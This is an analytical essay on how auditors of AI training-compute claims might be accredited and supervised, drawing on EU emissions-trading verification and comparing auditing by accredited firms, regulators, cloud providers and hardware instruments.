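# Accreditation and competence rules for auditors of AI training compute, drawn from EU emissions verification

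## What a training compute claim is, and how the EU has emissions reports checked

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Developers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The largest models take more than 10^25 FLOP. Laws in Europe and the United States place extra duties on developers whose models exceed a set amount of training compute. A compute claim is a developer's statement of how much training compute a model used, or that the model stayed below a legal threshold.

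Nobody independent currently has to check compute claims. Carbon dioxide emissions once posed a similar problem, since a company knows far more about its factory's emissions than any regulator does. Under the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), power stations, factories and airlines must hand over one allowance for every tonne they emit. They report their own emissions each year, a private firm called the verifier checks each report, and a national body accredits the verifier. A compute auditor is an independent person or firm that checks a compute claim. Whether one could work the same way depends partly on what kind of number training compute is.

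### Two ways to arrive at the number

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), set out the two standard methods. The hardware method starts from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation

The chips are the AI accelerators used in the run, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), and running time is how long the training lasted. Peak speed is the maximum number of operations per second that the datasheet lists for one chip. It depends on the number format, and a chip can typically perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, peaks at close to 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit format. Utilisation is the share of that peak that the run achieved. It is well below 100% because chips spend time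 waiting for data from memory and for earlier steps to finish. For language models it is usually 20% to 60%.

The parameter method ignores the machines and works from the design of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Tokens are the word fragments the model reads during training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the token forward through the model takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working backward to find out how each parameter should change takes about four. This form of the formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its subnetworks for each token, so only the active parameters count.

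Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A fuller calculation, which allows for the very long texts in part of the training, gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

The hardware method can test that result. Meta used 16,384 H100s. If they ran at 40% utilisation (an assumption, from the middle of the usual range), the cluster would perform 16,384 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 6.6 × 10^18 operations per second, or roughly 5.7 × 10^23 per day, and would need about 67 days to reach 3.8 × 10^25. That is plausible, since large training runs usually last two to four months. At 30% utilisation, the same total would take about 90 days. Anyone who knows when the run began and ended can therefore check the utilisation figure, or use a known utilisation to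 check the parameter count.

Parameter counts and dataset sizes are often trade secrets. Chip counts and running times are less sensitive, and a cloud company that rents out the chips may know them too. Partly for that reason, Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation, although they would have developers report both figures. The parameter method can attribute operations to a particular training technique, whereas a chip's usage log doesn't show which operations belong to which job when two jobs share the chip. Both methods are approximate, and their results can differ by a factor of two when some of the inputs are guesses.

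Neither formula specifies which operations to count, and this may be the harder part. The EU's AI Act refers to cumulative computation, and one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) extends that to activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment. Erben and colleagues would count computation that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's parameters. They would leave out abandoned experiments and the computation used to generate synthetic training data, though they acknowledge that the recital lists synthetic data among the things that enhance capabilities.

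The study considers an unusual case in which a developer combines ten existing models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. Adding up their training compute gives 10^26 FLOP, while counting only the largest gives 10^25. The study recommends counting only the largest because it is more practical, but acknowledges that a developer could exploit this to hide FLOP. Without a counting rule, two honest people with perfect records could report figures that differ by a factor of ten, and an auditor would have no basis for calling either one wrong.

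### Who must report, and to whom

In the EU, providers of general-purpose AI models must report training compute, mainly to the European Commission. Article 51(2) of the AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so may pose systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Article 52(1) requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will, and to include the information needed to demonstrate this. Classification brings further duties, including model evaluations, incident reports and cybersecurity. Under Article 52(2), a provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold.

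Article 53(1)(a) obliges providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, even for models below the threshold (the Act exempts some open-source models). Under Annex XI, the documentation must include the computational resources used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. Providers hand it over to the Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request.

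The Act therefore creates two kinds of compute claim. In the first, a provider states, with evidence, that its model used more than 10^25 FLOP. In the second, a provider says nothing, which implies that its model stayed below that threshold. Almost all of the incentive to misstate the number is in the second case, where the regulator may have no figure until it requests the documentation. The Commission can demand information under Article 91(1), but these articles don't require an outside checker, accredited or not, to review the figure.

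A compute claim can also be a forecast. Erben and colleagues argue that a provider knows it will cross the threshold once it commits resources to the main training run, days to two weeks before the run starts. They would have the provider notify at that point, with chip counts, expected utilisation and planned duration, and file more detail after training. Unlike an emissions report, which covers a year that has ended, the first notification would cover training that has not started, so an auditor could test only the plan and the reasoning behind it at that stage.

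In the United States, state laws set the thresholds. As signed in September 2025, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers of models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, starts from the same number. California's threshold determines which developers the law covers, but they do not have to report their operation count. Large developers in California must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that includes how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. Neither law, as signed, requires an accredited third party to confirm the operation count.

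State law may move in either direction. California is still deciding how to implement its act, and in *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect its choices to affect AI governance well outside the state. But a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists a December 2025 executive order against what it calls a costly compliance regime created by differing state laws.

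The federal government also once had a reporting rule, the Biden administration's Executive Order 14110. It required companies to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 FLOP per second, which is about 100,000 H100s, and cloud providers to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models on their machines. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

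### The White House accord

Outside auditors entered American AI policy on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that those controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the same thing. A committee of independent board members should receive reports from all of them and make sure that problems get fixed.

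The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, but Trump called it morally binding. Duball sees it as a decision to stay with self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

The administration's AI task force set deadlines when it met the signatories on 3 December (with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI). Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for its controls in place and will aim to have the independent board committee meet. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

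Oddly, the auditor arrives up to a month before the companies' own minimum standards for the controls it will assess.

Who may serve as an auditor is also unsettled. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord calls for outside assessments but doesn't specify who is fit to carry them out, how separate from the developer an assessor must be, or what happens when interests conflict. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter entry rules would presumably benefit it. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also from inside the trade, openly acknowledges that interest, arguing that a credible market protects careful auditors from cheaper and sloppier rivals. The complaint still seems right, because a commitment to hire "an auditor"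 guarantees very little if anyone can be one.

None of the four layers in Mascellino's account concerns the amount of computation used to train a model, so an auditor could meet all of the accord's requirements without looking at a chip count.

### One emissions report from start to finish

The EU ETS settles most of these questions before the auditor arrives. At an ammonia plant in Germany, for example, the operator (the company that runs the plant) first writes a monitoring plan for measuring and calculating the plant's emissions. The plan specifies which gas and fuel flows to measure, which meters to use, and how to convert the readings into tonnes of emissions. The competent authority, the public body in charge of the scheme in that country, must approve the plan. In Germany, this is the German Emissions Trading Authority (DEHSt). The operator then monitors its emissions according to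 the plan for a year and writes its report.

Before the operator can submit the report, it needs a verifier accredited for its type of activity, since no accreditation covers every type. In DEHSt's example, an operator that produces ammonia must find a firm accredited for activity group 8, which covers ammonia production.

The verifier's duties come from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018), usually called the Accreditation and Verification Regulation or AVR. They begin before the contract. The firm has to evaluate the risks of the job, make sure that the job falls within its scope of accreditation, confirm that it has competent people available, and work out how much time a proper check will take. The contract must allow it to charge for additional time if the plant's data flows turn out more complex than expected. (A verifier on a fixed fee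 would have a reason to stop looking.)

The verifier carries out the check with what the regulation calls "professional scepticism", examining whether the report is complete, whether the operator kept to its permit and approved plan, and whether the data are free from material misstatement. A misstatement is an omission, misrepresentation or error in the reported data, not counting the measurement uncertainty that the rules permit. It is material if it exceeds a set size or could change how the authority treats the report. The verifier needs clear and objective evidence for the total, and the operator's word is not enough. Normally the verifier also visits the plant to compare what is there with what the plan and the permit describe.

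If the operator is breaking the EU's monitoring rules, the verifier must say so in its verification report, even if the authority approved the plan that led to the breach. If the operator has made significant changes to its monitoring without approval, the verifier tells it to get approval, and records the missing approval if it does not arrive in time.

At the end, the verifier states with reasonable assurance whether the emissions report is free from material misstatement. Reasonable assurance means high confidence, short of certainty. The operator sends the report and the verifier's statement to DEHSt, which also enforces the scheme.

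DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body, assesses the verifier rather than the ammonia plant, and attests that the firm is competent and meets the rules. A firm accredited in one member state can in principle work in all of them. The operator chooses the verifier, but the regulation requires the verifier to be independent of both the operator and the competent authority.

The AI Act provides only part of this chain for compute. Providers make a claim in the Article 52 notification or the Annex XI documentation, and a public authority receives it. There is no monitoring plan, no verifier and no accreditation for checking compute. Erben and colleagues would have providers explain their estimation method and its assumptions when they notify, but nobody approves the method beforehand.

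The lack of an approved plan could matter more than the lack of a verifier. A verifier at the ammonia plant does not have to decide what counts as an emission, because the EU's rules and the approved plan already define it. Under today's rules, a compute auditor faced with the ten merged models would have to decide alone what counts as training compute, and the total could be 10^25 or 10^26 depending on that decision.

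### Understated figures and undeclared runs

Erben and colleagues distinguish two ways a compute claim can be wrong. A provider may report too little compute for a model it has declared, or it may leave out a large training run.

A small change to one input can produce an understated figure. Suppose a model used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. If its developer reports utilisation as 33% and changes nothing else, the total drops to 0.99 × 10^25, just under the European threshold. The 33% would not look suspicious because it is well within the normal range. Using the wrong peak speed from the datasheet or leaving out a late phase of training would have a similar effect, and either could be an honest mistake. Auditors are familiar with this kind of work, in which they test the inputs behind a number against records.

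An undeclared run is a different problem, because a verifier starts from a report. The AVR's definition of misstatement includes omissions, but only those in reported data. A verifier at the ammonia plant might well notice a boiler that the operator left out, but it will not notice a second plant in another town that never applied for a permit, because nobody has hired it to go there.

For compute, whether an undeclared run is like the boiler or the second plant depends on what the auditor gets to see. An engagement might cover one model trained on one cluster. If the contract gives the auditor the usage records of the whole cluster, the auditor might find six weeks of heavy use that no declared model explains. If it gives only the records of the declared run, the auditor won't see those six weeks. Neither contract would reveal a run on chips rented from another company. The remedies that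 Erben and colleagues list for undeclared runs mostly come from outside the developer: cloud providers that identify their largest customers, registers of big computing clusters, and protection for employees who report a breach.

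## The case for accredited private auditors

An auditor's findings depend on what the developer lets it see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for giving private auditors extensive access. It calls for independent experts to verify leading developers' safety and security claims and to compare the developers' practices with relevant standards. It gives a training compute figure as an example of a claim to verify. Some of the paper's 48 contributors work for organisations that already assess AI developers, so they have both relevant experience and a stake in the proposal.

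### Confidential facts

Customers, insurers and governments all want to know whether a developer's claims are true. Brundage and colleagues accept that developers have good reasons to keep secret many of the details that outsiders would need to check these claims, and that outsiders often need an expert to interpret the rest. They also don't trust developers to assess themselves, because the people who decide whether a model is safe enough to release are under pressure to release it. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning about what can happen when a manufacturer certifies too much of its own work. They propose that an outside expert read the confidential material and publish a conclusion, much as a financial auditor does with a company's books.

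This argument applies well to compute claims. A developer that publishes only its total training compute gives readers nothing to check it against. If it also publishes the parameter count and the number of training tokens, anyone can redo the multiplication, but the developer has disclosed two trade secrets. An auditor could look at both numbers in private and confirm the total.

The paper borrows methods from other fields to protect developers' secrets. Auditors could work on the developer's premises or on monitored laptops, under contracts that make them liable for leaks. Companies planning a merger already use "clean teams", whose members read the other side's confidential files but take no part in commercial decisions that those files could distort. The public might get a summary while the developer's board, and sometimes a regulator, gets the full report. If a developer refused access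 without a good reason, the auditor would count the refusal against the developer in its conclusions.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, unusually deep access so that it could judge how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it lists which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

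Readers of that assessment have to take METR's word for a good deal. Brundage and colleagues propose relying on assessors in this way, which makes sense only if someone has checked that the assessor is trustworthy.

### Estimates made from outside

Outsiders without access could also try to estimate training compute from public clues. Anthropic's chief science officer writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that public estimates of the training compute of Claude models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP.

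An outsider's estimate could put a model on the wrong side of California's threshold. Suppose a model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is well under the threshold. An outsider might plausibly assume twice as many chips as the developer used and a run 25% longer than it was, and would then arrive at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is well over it.

Outsiders also cannot easily discover such a mistake. In March 2025, Simon Willison's Weblog (2025) quoted a writer whom Anthropic had contacted after publication to explain that Claude Sonnet 3.7 would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model. The correction depended on Anthropic, the only party that knew the number, choosing to contact the writer.

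backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that only a later Twitter post established that Kaplan's figure includes post-training, the further training (much of it reinforcement learning) that follows a model's first pass through its data. Until then, the figure would have been hard to compare with California's threshold, which counts later fine-tuning. Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10^26.

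This is decent evidence that estimates are a poor substitute for access, but it comes from an interested party. Kaplan's statement is itself a compute claim that nobody outside the company has verified, and a low figure is convenient for a developer. Outsiders can't tell whether Kaplan is wrong or their own estimates were. An auditor with access to the records would help in either case, and an honest developer falsely suspected of crossing a threshold would have its own reason to want one.

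### Gaps in today's assessments

Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessment of AI developers as it stood in December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, who can send prompts to a model and read its answers. Developers' published reports often left out the evaluators' methods and sometimes their names. Contracts were private and varied, and developers could influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Most evaluators tested a model once, and developers often changed it afterwards without inviting them back. Few evaluators looked at how the company itself managed risk. Participation was voluntary, and evaluators depended on the developer's goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

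For a compute claim, the lack of access matters most. Someone who can only prompt a model can learn how it behaves, and perhaps roughly how large it is, but not how many chips trained it or for how long.

Access has improved in places since then, as METR's assessment shows. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's internal risk assessment teams. Among other metrics, they would monitor how Anthropic divides its compute among uses. This is still a voluntary arrangement at one developer.

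Desai complains that the White House accord never specifies who qualifies as an auditor, a gap that matters more because the accord should bring in more outside auditors. Desai imagines a developer that hires a firm to evaluate its safety controls, agrees on a narrow scope and receives a favourable report. If the firm helped to design those controls, it has assessed its own work. If the scope left out major risks, customers may mistake a limited finding for approval of the whole system. Similarly, an auditor might correctly confirm that one model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, and readers might take this to mean that the developer had trained nothing larger.

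Desai also doubts that either obvious group of candidates is qualified by default. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence. The article's remedies include minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of methods and conflicts of interest, and independent review of the quality of their work. Although Desai sells accredited services, the article recommends accreditation only "where appropriate", as one further way to verify competence and impartiality.

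### Private firms under public supervision

Governments could do the auditing themselves, and British and American government institutes already test some models before release. But Brundage and colleagues think most governments would struggle to hire and retain enough specialists, or to keep up as the technology changes. They also worry about concentrating power, because governments already write and enforce the rules. Private auditing would spread control over AI across institutions that are likely to fail in different ways.

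The paper argues that governments should set minimum requirements for auditors' independence and competence, accredit or supervise the firms, and impose consequences for negligent or misleading audits. It recommends an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialisms, and an "auditor of auditors". This would be a nonprofit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit listed companies in the United States. The body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

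The argument from expertise is weaker for compute than for safety in general. Working out how many operations a training run took is a much narrower job than judging whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and a regulator could plausibly learn to do it. The case for private compute auditors must therefore rest more on capacity and on developers' willingness to open their records to a firm under contract.

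Even a government that favours outside assessment may think accreditation premature. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compares three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance: certifying individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting firms. It backs certifying professionals. A consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and can then work towards certifying or registering professionals, possibly starting with AI auditors.

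The roadmap puts accreditation later because the market is too young. Firms' services vary so much that requirements covering them all would be hard to write, and accredited firms would have few standards to follow. The roadmap also cautions about certifying processes while good practice is still emerging, because a certificate could suggest a consensus "where it does not exist".

UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, is developing accreditation for firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The certificates cover a company's procedures, so they would not confirm that training a particular model took 9 × 10^24 operations.

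Only some of the British reasons apply to compute. The variety of services is hardly a problem, since compute auditors would all sell much the same service, but the shortage of standards is serious. If a scheme accredited firms now, each firm would have to decide for itself how to treat synthetic data or merged models, and accreditation would give all of their answers the same official standing.

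### Why emissions are the closer precedent

Brundage and colleagues draw their lessons from food and product testing, aviation and other safety-critical engineering, penetration testing (in which a company pays hackers to attack its systems) and financial auditing. They don't discuss emissions verification, which is reasonable given what they want from auditors. Their audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. They would also look at the whole company, including its safety culture, which can't be assessed by formula.

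A compute auditor would have a smaller job, much more like that of the verifier at the German ammonia plant, which checks one quantity against a written method and is not asked to judge whether the plant should exist. The auditor would trace chip counts, running times and utilisation to records, and would not have to decide whether the model was dangerous.

This likeness should also make compute auditors easier to supervise. Two competent auditors who apply one method to the same records ought to get nearly the same number, so an accreditation body could rework a sample of their calculations and see who had made mistakes. Two competent reviewers of a company's safety culture might disagree for good reasons, and a supervisor would find it much harder to tell a bad audit from a defensible difference of opinion. (Financial audits fall somewhere in between, because accounts mix countable sums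 with judgements about what things are worth.)

The nearest existing proposal for compute, which doesn't mention emissions, is Lifland (2026). *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* proposes that developers regularly report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that third-party auditors verify the reports, ideally with government support. The auditors would have to establish that the developer used the compute they can see as claimed, and that there is no other compute they can't see. These tasks correspond closely to catching an understated compute figure and catching an undeclared training run.

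*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) breaks the same idea into steps. The developer logs every job on its chips, including the chip type, hours used, time window and, for research jobs, the code and data. It sorts the jobs by purpose and publishes the share for each purpose, perhaps every two weeks, and an auditor checks the result. Dean and Larsen admit that it is hard to define which jobs count as making AI more capable.

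Their proposal concerns shares of a company's compute, not the total used for one model, but the same log would supply every input to the hardware formula except utilisation.

### What the case depends on

Emissions verifiers apply a settled method, and compute auditors would need one too. The counting rules that Erben and colleagues propose are not binding, so for now an auditor could confirm only that a developer had followed its own definition.

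Auditors would also need access to records they have reason to trust. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, point out that the evidence in audits of AI agents (systems that act with little supervision) usually comes from the system being audited. Even full access to the records proves little if the system, its provider or its host could have altered them unnoticed. The same worry applies to a training log that only the developer controls.

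Brundage and colleagues caution in a footnote that tracking compute across a company is technically challenging, and that in less intensive audits claims about compute use "will likely need to be taken on trust". This is slightly at odds with their choice of a compute figure as something to verify. Part of the explanation may be that they have undisclosed runs in mind, and confirming the total for one declared run should be easier. Still, the paper supports the principle of outside auditing better than it supports the view that anyone can already audit compute.

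There must also be people able to do the work, and British assurance firms already report trouble hiring for AI assurance generally. An accreditation body must then be able to judge their competence. DAkkS can judge a verifier's work against the EU's rules and the approved monitoring plan. An accreditation body for compute auditors would need staff who understand training runs and an agreed method for measuring compute. Without that method, it could check a firm's procedures and independence, but not whether the firm's figures were correct.

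## The cases for checking by regulators, cloud providers or hardware

Any scheme of accredited compute auditors would first need a public body to write the rules for counting compute. Once that body had hired people who understood the rules, it could reasonably do the checking itself. Other proposals would depend less on anyone's judgement, because they would take the compute figure from the company that rents out the chips or from instruments attached to the chips.

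### A public regulator

The best argument for checking by a regulator is that the developer doesn't pay it. A regulator also doesn't have to negotiate for access, since the AI Act already lets the Commission demand documents. The job might be small, because few companies train models at this scale. But the number of models is uncertain, and an office that could check a few dozen properly could not check thousands. Erben and colleagues projected how many models would have passed 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007.

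The study prefers that a standing body with its own technical staff keep the threshold up to date, rather than an automatic formula or reviews at fixed intervals, because permanent staff build up expertise and can respond quickly to a breakthrough. It also lists options for who should check compute claims, but does not recommend one. Still, an office able to judge whether 10^25 is the right threshold would have most of the skills needed to judge whether a model had crossed it.

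Such an office could begin by comparing the provider's hardware-based and parameter-based estimates with a third estimate, based on the energy consumption that providers must document.

Suppose a provider declares 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP and reports that training used 12 gigawatt-hours of electricity. If each H100 draws about one kilowatt, cooling included, that is 12 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, the chips would perform about 1.7 × 10^25 operations in that time. The gap would justify asking the provider for its inputs but would prove little, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a mismatch of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance in itself. A provider that had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP could report 0.9 × 10^25 and stay well below that threshold.

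A careful provider could underreport without creating a gap between the three estimates, because it supplies the inputs to all of them. If it cuts the running time, the token count and the energy figure by a third each, the estimates will agree as well as they did before. Erben and colleagues admit that comparing documents would not detect fraudulent reporting, and write that direct verification would require the authority or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware. Anyone checking with that access would be close to a compute auditor, whether or not the government employed them.

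A model's test scores give the regulator some evidence that the provider can't simply make up. As developers increase a language model's size, data and compute, its prediction errors fall in a fairly regular way, described by scaling laws. A regulator could therefore work backwards from test scores to a rough figure for the compute used in the main training run, and question any provider whose model performs too well for its declared total. But a developer with better algorithms would look just like one that had hidden half its compute. Kaplan's statement that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high suggests that false alarms might be common.

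Employees are probably a better source, since the people who run a cluster know how long it ran. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, and the study suggests that regulators consider whether more protection is needed.

### The cloud provider's records

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, which keep detailed records for billing. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), these records cover the types of chip, the hours used, the network connecting the chips, the power draw and the volume of data traffic. The paper surveys 20 ways to govern AI through hardware, including the use of these records, which it rates as usable today.

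Cloud providers can check a developer's claims against billing records, which the provider wrote for another purpose. If a developer says it trained a model on 16,000 chips for 60 days, but the provider billed it for 24,000, the developer has to explain the difference.

A regulator would want to know what kind of job the customer ran and how large it was. The kind of job is often easy to guess, because few customers other than AI developers need tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast shared network for weeks. Software can help with harder cases. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power consumption and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against a customer trying to disguise the job.

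The size of the job is harder to establish, because the records give only an upper bound. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 H100s for 100 days. At 40% utilisation, the chips could perform about 7 × 10^25 operations. If the developer declares a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the bill is consistent with that figure, but also with 6 × 10^25. The developer might have used the remaining chip time to answer customers' questions or run unsuccessful experiments. Data on the traffic between chips would narrow the range, although Erben and colleagues still regard the result as an upper bound.

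An upper bound can still be useful. A developer that rented 1,000 H100s for 100 days could not have reached 10^25 FLOP on them in 16-bit format, even at full speed. The rental bill alone might be enough to confirm a small developer's claim that it is below the threshold.

A cloud provider's records would show a developer's total compute only if the developer had no other chips. Ansari points out that each provider's records cover only its own machines, so nobody adds up a customer's use across several providers, and that the records leave out chips the developer owns.

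Confirmation by cloud providers is weakest when the developer and the cloud provider are the same company. Google, for example, trains models and also runs a cloud business. Its usage records may be accurate, but they come from the company whose claim they are supposed to confirm. A developer with its own cluster has no outside supplier of computing time either. xAI's cluster in Memphis reached 100,000 H100s in July 2024, and Meta has announced the purchase of 350,000. The method may therefore work worst for some of the largest developers, whose models matter most to the regulator.

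Regulators also face legal obstacles. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, it is unclear whether the AI Act gives regulators access to cloud companies' data, and those companies may not want to disclose what their customers do. Erben and colleagues therefore consider a voluntary arrangement in which a developer asks its cloud provider for the records and submits them as proof. It would be safer for the provider to send the records directly to whoever is checking, as a bank does when it confirms a client's balance to a financial auditor.

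Cloud companies could also check training runs before they start. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes a system in which developers notify a government or an international body of a large training run, and cloud companies confirm the notification before providing the chips. The scientists consider this technically feasible but do not address the politics. For rented chips, this system would deal with undeclared runs better than auditing a finished report would.

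### Instruments in the data centre

The UN Scientific Advisory Board finds hardware checks particularly attractive in disputes where the parties have no referee they all accept, which is why most of the detailed proposals concern treaties between rival states. Advocates of these checks also hope to protect secrets. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI governance credible without requiring states or companies to expose confidential information, whereas a human auditor has to read it.

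*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into three tasks, a division that also suits compute claims. A verifier has to confirm that declarations of how chips are used are accurate, that known data centres have no large undeclared uses, and that no hidden data centres exist. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of checks. Security features inside the chips could record what the chips do. Outside the chips, network taps would copy the data passing between them, and sensors would measure quantities such as power use. The other three layers, which depend on people, are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies.

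*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes one scheme for using the outside devices. As data moves through the network, a device computes a short string from it, called a cryptographic commitment. The string doesn't reveal the data, but anyone who later altered the data would get a different string. Afterwards, the developer sends the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and secured together. Computers there confirm that the data matches the strings, run the agreed tests and release only the results.

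In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose tapping every wire that carries information into or out of a cluster, so that an auditor could later pick a stretch of traffic and demand the data behind it. A neutral data centre could rerun samples of the training to test a compute claim. Power meters would help show whether the declared jobs account for everything the cluster did.

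A simpler idea is for the chips to count their own operations. H100s already contain counters that do this, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak protection against a determined cheat because firmware can access them. Ansari thinks they could still be used in the near term to regulate cooperative companies domestically. A compute auditor may be able to use them sooner than anything else proposed in this literature. Ansari cites an estimate that a tamper-resistant meter would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be in enough of the world's chips.

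Forecasts for the rest vary widely:

- Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as ready to implement, but expect that cheats could get around the chip-based and sensor-based layers until research makes substantial progress.
- Harack and colleagues judge that states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Some devices outside the chips might take only months.
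- The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports expert estimates that run from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

Engineers have since started building verification systems. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot system, which uses network taps and recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200s. One rack holds far fewer chips than the 16,384 on which Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B.

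The field may also be moving away from checking compute claims. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, sees growing interest in confirming that chips run only permitted models and do no training, which could support a pause. Lui writes that checking that a training run stayed below a given number of operations is arguably harder. Verifying a claim of 9 × 10^24 FLOP would require this harder check.

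People would still have plenty to do. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements and found on-site inspectors in seven of them. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* likewise combines its taps with physical monitoring. Somebody has to make sure that the taps cover every wire and that the owner hasn't built a way round them, and people may also have to decide what an ambiguous signal means. The two 2025 papers differ on how far to rely on insiders. Baker and colleagues think that any one of their layers, fully implemented, could verify compliance by itself, while Harack and colleagues doubt that checks based on personnel are reliable enough to be an agreement's only means of verification.

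Hidden sites remain a problem however good the instruments at known sites are. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit for reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. They would need more than nine months to reach California's threshold of 10^26, much longer than a normal training run. Satellites therefore offer decent protection against hidden training runs at California's threshold, but rather little at the EU's.

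### Whether the total still means enough

Accredited auditors, regulators, cloud companies and instruments would all be confirming the same figure, the amount of compute used to train a model. If training compute is becoming a weaker indicator of what a model can do, checking it may be misplaced effort, however it is done.

Erben and colleagues give several reasons to think that it does. DeepSeek spent only about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, yet this produced disproportionately large gains in reasoning. In another case, researchers used specialised fine-tuning to raise a small model's score on a mathematics test from 45% to 68%, with about 2% more compute. A model can also learn from synthetic data written by a larger model, whose training compute won't appear in the smaller model's total. Many models now reason at length before they answer, which uses compute after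 the training total is final.

These changes also make the total harder to check. Some newer training methods have the model generate large numbers of answers and then learn from them. In a cloud company's records, much of that work could look like serving customers.

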